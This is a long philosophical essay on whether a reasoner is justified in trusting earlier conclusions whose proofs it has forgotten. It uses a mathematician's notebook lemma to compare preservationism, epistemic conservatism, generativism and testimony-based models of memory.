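# How a reasoner can justify trusting its earlier conclusions without rederiving them

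## What it means to rely on an earlier conclusion

A reasoner relies on an earlier conclusion when it uses something it inferred before without repeating the inference. Anyone whose reasoning takes more than a few steps does this constantly. For example, an engineer may use last month's load calculation without redoing it, and a program may look up a result it stored an hour ago. What justifies using a conclusion when the reasoner is no longer considering the reasons for it? Justification here means whatever makes it reasonable, and not merely lucky, to hold a belief. Philosophers have mostly treated this question in the epistemology of memory, which studies what remembering can justify. The question also comes up in logic, where it concerns whether a formal system can prove that its own theorems are true, and in computing, where designers choose between recomputing a result and trusting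 a stored one.

Suppose a mathematician finds a proof of Lemma 12, a minor result she needs for a larger theorem, and writes "Lemma 12 holds" in her notebook. Later that day she reaches the step that needs the lemma, but she has forgotten the proof, so she reads the note and uses the lemma. If the lemma is false, her argument for the theorem fails, and her only evidence for the lemma is the note and whatever she remembers about writing it.

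### Why rederiving everything is no way out

She could prove the lemma again, but as a general policy, rederivation (repeating the whole inference from its premises) takes far too much work. Suppose the proof of each lemma from the third onwards uses the two lemmas before it. Reaching Lemma 12 takes 12 proofs if she keeps what she has proved, but 287 if she proves each lemma again every time it comes up. Reaching Lemma 30 by rederivation would take more than 1.6 million.

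Unlimited time would not make the policy work either. A derivation takes time, so when she reaches its last line, the first lines are already earlier conclusions. René Descartes saw this in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written around 1628. He allowed two routes to certain knowledge, intuition, which grasps a truth all at once, and deduction, which moves from one truth to the next. Deduction needs nothing evident at the present moment, he wrote in Rule III, because it works by "borrowing its certainty from memory". We know that the last link of a long chain connects with the first because we remember checking that each link joined the next.

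Descartes also proposed a remedy. Someone who has learnt in separate acts how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not yet see how A relates to E. In Rule VII, Descartes advises running through the relations several times, faster and faster, until the whole seems present at once. The run must be unbroken, since a single oversight destroys the certainty of the conclusion. This plausibly works for five magnitudes. But Descartes himself says it leaves "hardly any parts to the care of memory", so some reliance on memory remains, and no amount of rehearsal would let someone take in a forty-page proof at once. He similarly conceded that when a survey covers many separate items, often nobody could live long enough to go through them all, so the inquirer must sort them into classes and examine those.

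Half a century later, John Locke discussed almost the same case as the mathematician's in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*. He describes a man who once followed the proof that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, and who now "retains the memory of the conviction, without the proofs". Locke says he used to place this state "between opinion and knowledge", as if the man were only believing his own memory, but on reflection he decided that it is true knowledge, reached in a different way. The man remembers that he was once certain of the proposition, and because relations between unchanging things do not change, what he once knew about triangles is still true. He therefore knows it for as long as he remembers having known it.

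Locke gives two further reasons for this. Newton, reading a proposition in his own book, surely knows it to be true, though he does not have the whole chain of intermediate ideas in mind. And if the permanence of mathematical relations were not a good enough ground for knowledge, a geometer would have to repeat a proof for every new triangle.

The argument has a gap. Permanence guarantees only that a lemma doesn't change from true to false, or from false to true, between morning and afternoon. Locke moves from "he was once certain" to "he once knew", but only the second phrase rules out a mistake in the original proof. A few pages later he acknowledges that such mistakes happen, observing that memory does not always retain every step of a long deduction exactly, so that people "embrace often falsehood for demonstrations". The mathematician therefore needs some reason to think that her certainty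 in the morning was the kind that goes with a correct proof.

### What she might have in the afternoon

How good a reason she has depends on what survives from the morning, and the notebook case can be filled in differently.

A reasoner may have only her earlier conclusion. She sees "Lemma 12 holds" on the page, but has no proof and no view about how often such lines turn out to be right. She may not even be sure that she proved the lemma, since she might have written the line as a working assumption to check later. If the line still gives her any reason to believe the lemma, that reason must come solely from the fact that she once believed it or now seems to remember that it is true. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether that is enough.

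The mathematician may instead have the conclusion with a record of its proof. This was Descartes's other remedy. In Rule XVI he advises writing down whatever must be retained, in concise symbols, because memory is "often unreliable" and writing frees the mind for the matter in hand. Checking a written proof differs from rederiving the conclusion because she only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, not find the argument again. She can also turn back the page when she loses her place. She still relies on memory while she reads, though for much shorter stretches, and she relies on the paper as well. Some records contain less than a full proof. From "By induction, using Lemma 9", she can learn where to look but not whether the induction works.

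She may instead have the conclusion and know how reliable her proofs are. Suppose she has marked 200 lemmas as proved over the years, and colleagues who checked them all found mistakes in four. This record bears on Lemma 12 only indirectly, as evidence of her reliability. It still has real weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* reports that Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, and separately Jennifer Lackey, have argued that someone who knows she is a generally careful believer has support for a remembered belief whose origin is unclear. But a success rate of 98 percent supports every line in the notebook equally, including the four bad ones, whereas a written proof could show her which lines are bad.

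For knowledge of reliability to justify a conclusion, someone must also have proved that conclusion at some point. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post about trust between automated reasoners, describes a young mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis adviser accepts it. She has carefully established that the adviser reasons exactly as she does. The adviser accepted the theorem from her own adviser on equally good grounds, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked the reliability of the previous person, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. A reader's comment applies the same regress to a single AI, which trusts X on Saturday because it knew X on Friday, having kept no proof, and knew X on Friday because it knew X on Thursday. Human notebooks have a first page, so the regress stops there, and trust in the later entries depends on whether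 the first entry records a proof or a hunch.

### Justification, defeaters and credence

A belief can be true without being justified. If the mathematician had written "Lemma 12 holds" in the morning because a coin came up heads, the lemma might still be true, but her belief in it that afternoon would be right only by luck. Philosophers also distinguish prima facie justification, which is enough unless something counts against the belief, from overall justification.

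A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If a colleague mentions that Lemma 9 has a counterexample, and the mathematician knows that she often uses Lemma 9, she has a defeater for Lemma 12. The information need not be correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes someone who remembers that Plato taught Aristotle, but whose friends, as a prank, give them bogus but convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. The person's belief is true, but they have no justification for it while the prank fools them.

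Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and it can be interpreted as a price. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) imagine a share that pays one dollar if a given sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A mathematician with credence 0.95 in Lemma 12 would then consider 95 cents the fair price for a share in it.

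The mathematician's modest doubt about Lemma 12, which she has in fact proved, is sensible, but standard probability theory does not allow it. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of Lemma 12, if it is true, as of that sum. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π.

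### What justification depends on

Internalists about justification hold that it depends only on a person's mental life, so two people who are mentally alike are equally justified in believing the same things. Externalists hold that facts outside the mind can also make a difference. For example, two mathematicians might have the same thoughts and experiences all day, and each might read "Lemma 12 holds" in her own handwriting. The second has an office-mate who secretly alters entries in her notebook, though he hasn't changed this one. An internalist must count the two as equally justified, but an externalist can say that the second is less justified, because reading her notebook has become an unreliable way to find out what she proved.

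A separate dispute is whether justification at a given moment depends directly only on how things are at that moment, as time-slice theories hold, or also on the past, as historical theories hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this division is independent of the one between internalism and externalism. An internalist can hold a historical theory by counting a person's past mental life.

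The philosopher Thomas Kelly devised a pair of cases to favour the historical side. *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, a recent study of memory and justification, sets out the cases and then resists them. Two diners each want to tip 20 percent and plan to work out 10 percent of the bill and double it. The first has a bill of $15.50 and correctly arrives at $3.10. The second has a bill of $13.50, makes a substantial error, and also arrives at $3.10. At that moment both forget the amount of the bill, and their minds are now alike in every relevant way. Kelly judges that only the first is justified in believing that $3.10 is 20 percent of the bill. If he is right, the difference in justification must lie in how each diner reached the figure.

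*About Time (and Place and Memory)* replies that the cases work only if the diners' present experience is almost blank. If the figure feels familiar, or seems to follow from steps that the diner recalls as sound, a time-slice theorist can say that this present impression justifies the belief for both diners. The notebook case supports this response better than Kelly's diners do, because a mathematician who botched the proof in the morning reads the same confident line as one who got it right. Whether the two mathematicians are therefore equally justified is a large part of the problem of forgotten evidence, which concerns beliefs that people keep after forgetting their reasons for them.

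### Looking back and looking forward

In the afternoon the mathematician asks whether she may trust what she concluded that morning, whereas in the morning she could have asked whether she may trust what she would conclude later. These questions are easy to confuse, and much of the formal work addresses the second. Garrabrant and colleagues list "self-trust" among the marks of good reasoning, by which they mean expecting one's *future* beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than one's present beliefs. Work on provability has often addressed the second question too. As another reader remarks under *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, the aim there is an agent that can trust its successors, though trusting its ancestors would be easier to arrange.

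The best-known forward-looking rule for credences is van Fraassen's Reflection principle, named after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Write P₀ for a person's earlier credences and P₁ for the later ones. The principle is then

P₀(A | my later credences are P₁) = P₁(A).

If I suppose this morning that by tonight I shall be 70 percent confident of rain tomorrow, then on that supposition I should be 70 percent confident now. The rule is sensible when the later self has learned something and bad advice when the later self will be drunk or forgetful. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, therefore adds a mirror image for changes of the second sort:

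P₁(A | my earlier credences were P₀) = P₀(A).

Someone who has forgotten the details of a forecast, but remembers being 70 percent confident after reading it, should return to 70 percent confidence.

The two rules cannot both govern the same change, because each self would then defer to the other, which is possible only if their credences were the same all along. So before using either rule, a person must judge which of the two positions is better, and Spohn leaves that judgment to the person. Drawing conclusions about trusting a past self from results about trusting a future one requires this extra step. A theorem showing that a reasoner should expect its beliefs to improve does not justify the mathematician in deferring to her morning self. If anything, it favours her afternoon self, unless she has grounds for thinking that she is now in a worse position to judge Lemma 12.

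She often has such grounds, since losing a proof without gaining anything is a change for the worse. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) uses cases in which a person's evidence deteriorates in this way to argue that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence. Spohn, however, limits his own rule to empirical propositions and says that the epistemology of the formal sciences needs different methods, so applying the rule to a lemma in the notebook is an extension by analogy.

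He also leaves open what to do when a person first forgets something and then learns something else. The mathematician is in that position once she has forgotten her proof and then heard the news about Lemma 9, because she never had the proof and the news at the same time. On Spohn's analysis, the opinion worth deferring to is the one she would now hold if she had heard the news without forgetting anything. She would have withdrawn Lemma 12 if the proof used Lemma 9, and kept it otherwise. Without the proof, or at least a note of what it used, she cannot tell which.

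## Memory as a store that keeps justification

Suppose the mathematician gets no bad news about Lemma 9 and doesn't need her notebook. In the afternoon she remembers that Lemma 12 holds, although she could no longer prove it. On the standard account, she may use it because her belief was justified in the morning and memory has kept the justification along with the belief. This view, called preservationism, holds both that memory passes on the justification a belief already had and that it adds none of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher can accept one claim without the other, for example by holding that memory usually keeps justification and occasionally creates some.

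### Burge on long proofs

The best-known modern defence of this view is Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993), which starts from Descartes's point that long deductions rely on memory. On Burge's account, the mathematician's last step has two premises, Lemma 12 and the statement that Lemma 12 implies the theorem. She doesn't add that she remembers proving the lemma and that her memory is good. Memory makes the lemma available again as something she has already accepted, but memory itself is not part of the argument.

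Burge's reason is that all reasoning takes time, so if the mere possibility of a memory failure meant that an argument needed a premise about memory, every argument would need one. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, quote his conclusion that "not all reasoning must use premises about memory or the past". Burge wants mathematical proofs to remain a priori, meaning that no part of their justifying force comes from the specifics of sense experience. A proof with a premise about memory would rest partly on psychology, because the reliability of someone's memory is an empirical matter.

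If she has no premise about memory to offer, what justifies her in using the lemma? Burge's answer is that she has an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that he divides warrant, his general word for a belief's good standing, into justification, which consists in reasons the person has, and entitlement, which a person can have without being able to state or even understand it. A small child is entitled to believe what she sees, though she couldn't say why eyesight deserves trust. Entitlement still has conditions, since it must come from a reliable competence that is working properly. (Burge's "justification" is narrower than the ordinary use of the word followed here, which covers entitlement too.)

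Burge later added an argument that the warrant must be the original one. He says that a reasoner who reuses a step presupposes that its warrant has not changed, because otherwise she would have to establish the step again before going on. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, doubts that this follows, since the reused step needs some warrant but not obviously the original. If he is challenged on something he proved last week and uses today, he will answer that he proved it last week and will not produce the proof. Lemma 12 is such a case. Burge's argument does show that reasoners must be able to reuse steps without proving them again, but the morning's proof may not be what justifies the mathematician in the afternoon.

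*Content Preservation* is also the source of the Acceptance Principle, under which anyone who understands a claim put to them as true is entitled to believe it unless stronger reasons count against doing so. Burge supports it by arguing that intelligible speech is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. If the principle covered memory, the mathematician could accept Lemma 12 because it comes to mind as true, whatever happened in the morning. Matthen reads it that way in *Is Memory Preservation?*, but Burge told McGrath that he meant it only for what other people tell us. As McGrath reads Burge, a hearer can be entitled to believe a speaker who had no good grounds, but a belief that began without warrant gains none by staying in memory. McGrath sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently.

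Christensen and Kornblith raise a further difficulty using the example of Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learnt it. She may have followed a proof, taken her teacher's word, or heard it from another student after considering whether he was lying. If relying on memory were enough to make her belief a priori, her belief that George Washington was president would be a priori too. But no long proof would be a priori if relying on memory ruled that out. Burge can say that it depends on how she learnt the theorem, but then two people with the same beliefs, reasons and memories could differ in whether their belief is a priori, because one of them worked through a proof twenty years ago. Christensen and Kornblith don't regard this as a refutation. Someone who sided with Kelly about the two diners has already accepted that forgotten events can make this kind of difference.

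### Forgotten evidence

Most people have forgotten their evidence for most of what they believe. McGrath is sure there were three Punic Wars, but little else he knows about those wars supports that number. He has just seen a forecast of rain for later in the week, which is better evidence than he has for the number of wars, yet it would be unreasonable for him to be more confident about the rain. The problem of forgotten evidence is to explain what justifies beliefs like the one about the wars. The mathematician's belief in Lemma 12 raises the same problem.

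Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman say that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Because memory works on beliefs that someone already has, Goldman requires both that those beliefs were justified and that true beliefs mostly remain true when recalled. The mathematician's belief in Lemma 12 is justified if she proved the lemma carefully and her memory rarely garbles lemmas. Even if her memory never altered anything, her remembered lemmas would be true only as often as the ones she stored. That would be 98 percent of the time if she had proved them with her usual reliability, and about half the time if she had tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each one.

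This view adds a theory of justification to preservationism, and it has trouble accounting for what people learn later. Suppose the forgotten proof used Lemma 9, she has no idea that it did, and she now learns that Lemma 9 is false. If her belief in Lemma 12 stays justified, it does so even though its only source has been discredited. If it doesn't, she has lost her justification by learning something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with Lemma 12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this dilemma to Matthew Frise. McGrath takes a firm position on a similar case, in which a family friend once told you that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reform and you have forgotten who told you. McGrath holds that learning the friend is unreliable gives you no reason to drop the belief.

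Preservationism also has trouble with degrees of justification. The mathematician should presumably lose some justification when she forgets a very strong proof, but if memory keeps all of it, she loses none. Frise adds that preservationists may have to say she is fully justified if she tries and fails to recall whether Lemma 12 is true, but less justified if she recalls it dimly. Goldman avoids the problem by saying that memory keeps a belief justified without specifying how strongly.

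Internalists look for something in her present state of mind that justifies her belief. John Pollock, and later Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, proposed seeming recollection: when she considers Lemma 12, she seems to remember that it is true, and this supports her belief much as a visual experience supports a belief about what is in front of her. McGrath doubts the comparison. When someone sees or even hallucinates a dagger, something appears to be there, but nothing appears in this way when someone seems to remember that an equation has two solutions. People also use remembered facts in the middle of an argument without any special feeling of remembering. They usually don't infer the fact from such a feeling either, but simply continue to believe it.

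The proposal has a bigger gap, which philosophers call the problem of stored beliefs. While the mathematician is at lunch and not thinking about algebra, she has no experience of seeming to remember Lemma 12, but she presumably hasn't lost her justification for believing it. Reliabilists can point to the memory process that keeps the belief. Internalists have mostly appealed to her disposition to recall the lemma when asked. Goldman objected that being disposed to have evidence is not the same as having it. In his example, someone has forgotten a childhood telephone number but would recognise it if asked about that very number. Until then, that person has no justification for any belief about the number. Thomas Senor adds, in his older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that what people experience when they recall something depends on the cue, how much attention they pay and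 what else is on their minds. So there may be no single answer to what the mathematician would experience if Lemma 12 came up.

### Holding a belief as a reason to keep it

McGrath's own answer is epistemic conservatism, the view that anyone who believes something is prima facie rational in continuing to believe it. Only a special reason to give up the belief can defeat that rationality, and a general worry that memory is fallible is not such a reason. The mathematician believes Lemma 12 and has no special reason to give it up, so she may keep believing it even when she is away from her desk. She doesn't need to feel that she remembers it, and it doesn't matter how she came to believe it.

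This looks far too generous. Someone who falls for the gambler's fallacy had no good reason for his belief before he formed it, and merely forming it doesn't seem to give him one. McGrath replies that the man still remembers his reasoning, so he has everything he needs to see that it was bad. On McGrath's view, having the materials for a defeater is enough to defeat the belief, even if he hasn't put them together. McGrath limits this to defeaters that ordinary competence could assemble. Gottlob Frege's beliefs already contained the materials for Bertrand Russell's paradox, which refuted Frege's Axiom V, but finding the paradox took brilliance, so Frege was rational to believe the axiom until Russell wrote to him. By the same standard, a mathematician who remembers a proof with an obvious gap isn't rational in keeping the lemma, but one whose proof has a subtle gap may be.

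A second worry is double counting. While she still has the proof in mind, believing the lemma shouldn't make her any surer of it. McGrath suggests that the two supports may simply not add up, or else that a belief supports itself only when the person lacks information about her past evidence. On the second suggestion, the belief starts to support itself as she forgets the proof. A referee pointed out that this has an odd result. If someone concludes that a brother-in-law is having an affair after seeing him several times with an unfamiliar woman, and then takes a pill that erases the memory of those sightings, the belief gains support. McGrath grants that this is counterintuitive, but answers that the person loses other things by taking the pill, such as knowledge or reliability.

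David Christensen complains that conservatism favours a person's beliefs merely because they are hers. He imagines meeting an expert on fish while carrying a device that will find a point on which the two of them disagree and replace his belief with hers. He should obviously use it, so his own opinions seem to have no special standing. McGrath compares using the device to asking the expert a question, which is sensible but doesn't show that Christensen's beliefs were unreasonable until then. McGrath says a belief is worth keeping because of a presumption that beliefs in general are well formed and well maintained, not because of whose it is. This defence seems to depend mostly on that presumption, which is more plausible for some reasoners than for others. The mathematician's record of 196 sound proofs in 200 supports it, but a careless mathematician would be relying on a presumption that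 is false of her.

### Forgotten defeat

McGrath describes someone who believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because a six-year-old said so. The reason was bad and the belief is false. Years later, the person has forgotten the source and holds the belief alongside everything else they know about Rome. The mathematician could be in the same position. Suppose that in the morning she checked Lemma 12 in three cases, guessed that it was true in general and believed it. By the afternoon she remembers only that Lemma 12 holds. The problem of forgotten defeat is whether such a belief is now justified.

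If seeming to remember something justifies believing it, a belief that began as a guess can become justified once its origin is forgotten, because it can feel just like a belief that was proved. Conservatism has the same result, since the reasoner no longer remembers what would defeat the belief. Preservationists deny that forgetting what was wrong with a belief can justify it. The belief was unjustified at first and nothing has happened since to improve it, or as Alexander Jackson puts it, "garbage in, garbage out". Senor argues that if forgetting good evidence doesn't take justification away, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't supply any.

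McGrath thinks the preservationist verdict implies absurd advice. If the mathematician isn't rational in keeping the lemma, she ought to drop it and keep the lemmas she proved properly, even though she can now find nothing that distinguishes it from them. A preservationist may reply that the mathematician is merely blameless in keeping it. McGrath answers that this blamelessness must then be explained, and that of the two views only conservatism can explain it.

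He seems right about what she can reasonably do at three o'clock with what she has. But if she wants to build a theorem on Lemma 12, she needs the lemma to be true, and forgetting that it was a guess doesn't make it more likely to be true. The preservationists are right about that, although she can't apply their verdict to herself.

Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, tries to combine the two views. He argues that a remembered belief needs justification twice, once for adopting it and again for retaining it, and that seeming memories provide the second. He therefore rejects both the idea that a memory experience gives a belief a fresh foundation and the idea that memory merely preserves the belief's original justification. If she had only guessed Lemma 12, her belief would lack the first justification, however familiar the lemma felt. If she had proved it properly, her belief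 could still lack the second, if by the afternoon she no longer seemed to remember the lemma and kept believing it only because her theorem needed it. On Huemer's view, forgetting a belief's bad origin doesn't make the belief justified, but McGrath objects that Huemer must also call the person with the Hannibal belief unjustified. The appeal to seeming memories also doesn't explain what justifies her belief during the lunch hour.

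### Whether memory can create justification

Generativists hold that memory can create justification, and Jennifer Lackey's *Memory as a generative epistemic source* argues for this view. Senor's *Preserving Preservationism* (2007) describes one of her cases in detail. Friends have persuaded a student called Nora that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an atheist who is in fact very reliable, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. Caught off guard, she believes him. Her opinion of atheists counts against the belief, so at first she doesn't know that what he said is true. Years later that opinion has faded but nothing else has changed, and Lackey says Nora now knows it is true.

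In the equivalent case, the mathematician has a correct proof of Lemma 12, but a respected colleague wrongly tells her that the method is invalid. She can't stop believing the lemma, and after a month she has forgotten the remark. Has memory given her a justification that she lacked?

Senor first replies that forgotten defeaters can go on defeating, just as forgotten evidence goes on justifying. His better reply is that even if Lackey were right about Nora, memory would not have created any justification. Nora had prima facie justification from the start, because Calvin told her, but a defeater blocked it. Sources such as perception supply prima facie justification. A museum visitor who sees a red parchment gets it from looking, even if a misplaced sign about red lighting then defeats it. To show that memory does the same, Lackey would need a belief that starts with no prima facie justification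 and gains some by being held in memory. In Nora's case and the mathematician's, forgetting only removes what was blocking the justification.

In another kind of case from Lackey, someone sees a scene without noticing a detail, and forms a belief about the detail only when recalling the scene later. The justified belief is new, and Senor grants that memory helped to produce it. Kourken Michaelian notes that the information was already stored. This kind of case doesn't help with Lemma 12, because the mathematician already believed the lemma in the morning.

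In The Brains Blog's *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019), Jordi Fernández sides with the generativists but doesn't accept all their arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a memory of an event represents both what happened and where the memory came from. If I remember a red door, the memory also represents itself as coming from my having seen one. That information wasn't in the original perception, and since memory is reliable, I am justified in believing it. Similarly, if the mathematician remembers writing the last line of the proof, her memory may justify a new belief, that she once proved Lemma 12. But this belief is about her past, so she still needs a further step to get from having apparently proved the lemma to its being true.

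### Memory that reconstructs

Part of preservationism's appeal comes from picturing memory as an archive that returns records unchanged. Christensen and Kornblith call this the Hall of Records view and say that psychology has overturned it. People's interests and background beliefs affect what they commit to memory, how it is stored and what they later recall. Remembering often produces new content, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this doesn't generally make memories less accurate. Michaelian argues in *Generative memory* (2011) that reliabilists should accept that a memory which reliably generates new content also generates justification for believing it.

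The evidence that memory is constructive is clearest for episodic memory, the memory of events from one's own life. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, set demanding conditions for memory to generate justification. They argue that some cases meet these conditions, based on research into event completion, in which people remember a part of an event that they never saw. Fabrice Teroni has suggested that episodic memory can generate justification, while semantic memory, the memory of facts, only preserves it. On this view, a reasoner's memory that Lemma 12 is true would be semantic and would only preserve justification.

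Some philosophers think that the mind also constructs the facts it remembers. Matthen holds that memory stores a trace from which the mind rebuilds a belief, even a simple one such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. His best evidence comes from facts that go out of date. He once believed that a certain chef ran a Vancouver restaurant. When he heard that someone else now ran it, he concluded that the chef used to run it. Memory had evidently kept something that could yield either belief, depending on what else he knew. This argument is weakest for mathematical conclusions, because a lemma never needs this kind of updating. Matthen himself lists "7 + 5 = 12" among the eternal propositions.

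Christensen and Kornblith give a pair of cases that carries over more easily. Sophie and Sam each learnt, for good reasons they have since forgotten, that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Sophie still remembers it only because it fits with what she learnt on an excellent course. Sam still remembers it only because it fits with a crackpot book which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb, though the book doesn't discuss who arrived first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If so, a good origin isn't enough for justification, even together with a seeming memory, since Sam has both. A mathematician might likewise remember Lemma 12 only because it suits a mistaken picture of her subject. Christensen and Kornblith don't say how often this happens with mathematical beliefs, which they call an empirical question that isn't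 easy to answer.

Reconstruction can also change the content of a conclusion. Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann argue that losing detail may improve a belief, since a vaguer claim is more likely to be true. But losing a detail from a lemma can easily make the claim stronger. If the mathematician proved Lemma 12 for finite groups and remembers it as a lemma about all groups, the morning's proof doesn't justify what she now believes.

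## Memory as testimony from an earlier self

Preservationists trace the mathematician's right to use Lemma 12 back to her proof. She could also treat her earlier self as a witness who examined the lemma this morning and concluded that it was true. On this witness model, the earlier conclusion is evidence whose weight depends on how reliable the witness is. She doesn't need to have kept any of the proof, but she does need some idea of how often she gets such things right.

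### What the witness's word is worth

Unlike preservationism, the witness model can give her a number. Suppose she finds a note that reads "p", and its author judges such questions correctly 95 percent of the time, whether p is true or false. Her prior, P(p), is her credence in p before she takes the note into account. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives

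P(p | note) = 0.95 × P(p) / [0.95 × P(p) + 0.05 × (1 − P(p))].

If her prior is 0.5, her credence becomes 0.95. If her prior is 0.01, it becomes 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 0.16.

The figure is low, even though the author is equally reliable in both cases, because most claims this unlikely are false. Suppose she judges 10,000 such claims. About 100 are true, and she endorses 95 of them. The other 9,900 are false, and she mistakenly endorses 5 percent of them, or 495. Only 95 of her 590 endorsements are right, even though she judged 95 percent of the claims correctly. Her note is still strong evidence, because it makes p sixteen times as probable as before. But someone who finds a conclusion this surprising in her own handwriting should think it about five times as likely to be a mistake as to be true.

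The mathematician can't put her 98 percent record directly into this formula, because it is the share of lemmas marked as proved that turned out to be correct, averaged over unsurprising and surprising lemmas. The formula requires the rate at which she marks false lemmas as proved. If she marked only one false lemma in a thousand as proved, but 95 percent of the true ones, the note would raise her credence from 0.01 to about 0.91. A surprising lemma that she proved therefore deserves much more trust than a surprising hunch, provided that she rarely marks false lemmas as proved.

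She must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she reads the note and also seems to remember the lemma, the two aren't independent evidence, because both come from the morning's work. Treating them as independent would wrongly raise her confidence from 0.16 to 0.78. The 95 percent figure also covers two kinds of error, misjudging the lemma and miswriting the judgment. An author who judges correctly 97 percent of the time, and writes down what she judged 98 percent of the time, produces a correct note about 95 percent of the time.

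### Barnett's detective

The arithmetic suits a note, but it may not suit remembering. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett (2015) argues that a diary is like testimony but memory is not. In his main example, a detective examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. He later tells the chief of police, without recalling the clues as he speaks. Whether the detective is justified seems to depend on whether the clues were good evidence. The chief doesn't know the clues, so whether he is justified depends on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion. When he finds an old diary entry saying that it was Plum, he seems to be in the chief's position.

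In the chief's case, Barnett defends what he calls the naive theory of testimony. When someone tells you that p, you first learn only that they said so, and you may believe p only if you have justification for thinking them sincere and reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionists liken testimony to inference and place a fairly heavy burden on the hearer, while anti-reductionists liken it to perception or memory and ask less. Barnett stays neutral on part of this dispute, since he allows that the hearer's justification for trusting speakers might be a default entitlement rather than something learned from experience.

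His argument for the naive theory uses a case called Two Sources. Sherlock tells you that p, and Clouseau tells you that q, which is unrelated. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons, while Clouseau is unreliable and has none, but nothing in your evidence favours either man. You believe them both. Symmetrical theories of testimony count your two beliefs as equally justified, however the remaining details are filled in. Asymmetrical theories count your belief in p as better justified in some versions of the case. Reliabilism is asymmetrical because Sherlock really is reliable. Transmissivism is also asymmetrical, because it holds that a speaker's reasons can justify a hearer who doesn't have them.

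Suppose an asymmetrical theory is right, and you are justified in believing p but not q. Barnett assumes that for any claim, some attitude must be justified, so if you aren't justified in believing q, you are justified in withholding belief from it. You could then justifiably believe Sherlock while withholding belief from Clouseau. But you have no reason to rate one man above the other, so this would be flagrantly irrational. An externalist can reply that justification and rationality are different. Barnett answers that externalists already accept some connection between them, because they agree that strong evidence against a source defeats a belief based on it. That concession doesn't help with Two Sources, where each belief looks fine alone and the problem is the combination.

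Memory gives a different result. Suppose you came to believe p on Monday for good reasons and q on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without thinking of your reasons, though you still remember them. Barnett judges that only your belief in p is justified. Here it would not be irrational to keep p and give up q, because you could recall your reasons for q and see that they are bad.

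He contrasts this with the diary model of memory, which he attributes to Descartes, Roderick Chisholm, Feldman and Pollock. On that model, when you recall p you first become aware that you seem to remember it, and you may believe it only if you have justification for trusting both your memory and your earlier judgment. Reasons you could recall but don't are like unread pages of the diary, and don't help justify the belief. The model therefore treats Monday's and Tuesday's beliefs alike.

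Barnett uses a diary to test whether memory differs from testimony because people are responsible for their own mistakes and not for other people's. The diary contains two conclusions, one reached for good reasons and the other for bad ones. Its owner has forgotten everything and reads only the conclusions. She is to blame for the bad entry, but that doesn't help her tell it from the good one, so she would be irrational to believe only one of them. The difference between memory and testimony therefore depends on whether she remembers a conclusion or reads it, not on whether it came from her or from someone else.

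### Reasons a person still has

Barnett explains the difference by linking a belief's justification to its rational explanation, which consists of the considerations that convince the person it is true. Under his principle, Connection, any reasons that justify a belief are the reasons for which the person holds it. The clues are still the detective's reason for believing it was Plum when he reports to the chief. When he reads the diary years later, he forms a new belief, and his reason is that the diary names Plum.

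If the diary model were right, a person's reasons would change whenever their attention moved. A belief about a friend's name, like the mathematician's belief in Lemma 12 over lunch, continues while no memory impression supports it. Barnett finds it implausible that such an impression becomes the reason for the belief at the moment of recall. Pollock argued that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so they never have a whole argument in mind. Barnett replies that someone who believes every step of an argument has it in mind in the ordinary sense, unless stored beliefs are outside the mind. Descartes thought something like this. He held that the brain stores most memories in its folds and that the mind has to retrieve them.

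Barnett's argument defends a mathematician who has set her proof aside but could still produce it, and does much less for one who has forgotten it. He deliberately limits it to cases in which people keep their evidence, and he expects the diary model to contribute something to the harder cases. McGrath objects to telling the mathematician to drop a belief that began as a guess and keep the lemmas she proved, when she can't tell them apart. Barnett makes the same objection to believing Sherlock and not Clouseau. He also warns that the step from "not justified in believing" to "justified in withholding" is less straightforward for forgotten evidence than Feldman supposed. Even so, Connection doesn't help the mathematician who has forgotten her proof, because a proof she has entirely lost can hardly be what convinces her now. On Barnett's argument, her position seems closer to the diary reader's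 than to that of the detective who still has his clues.

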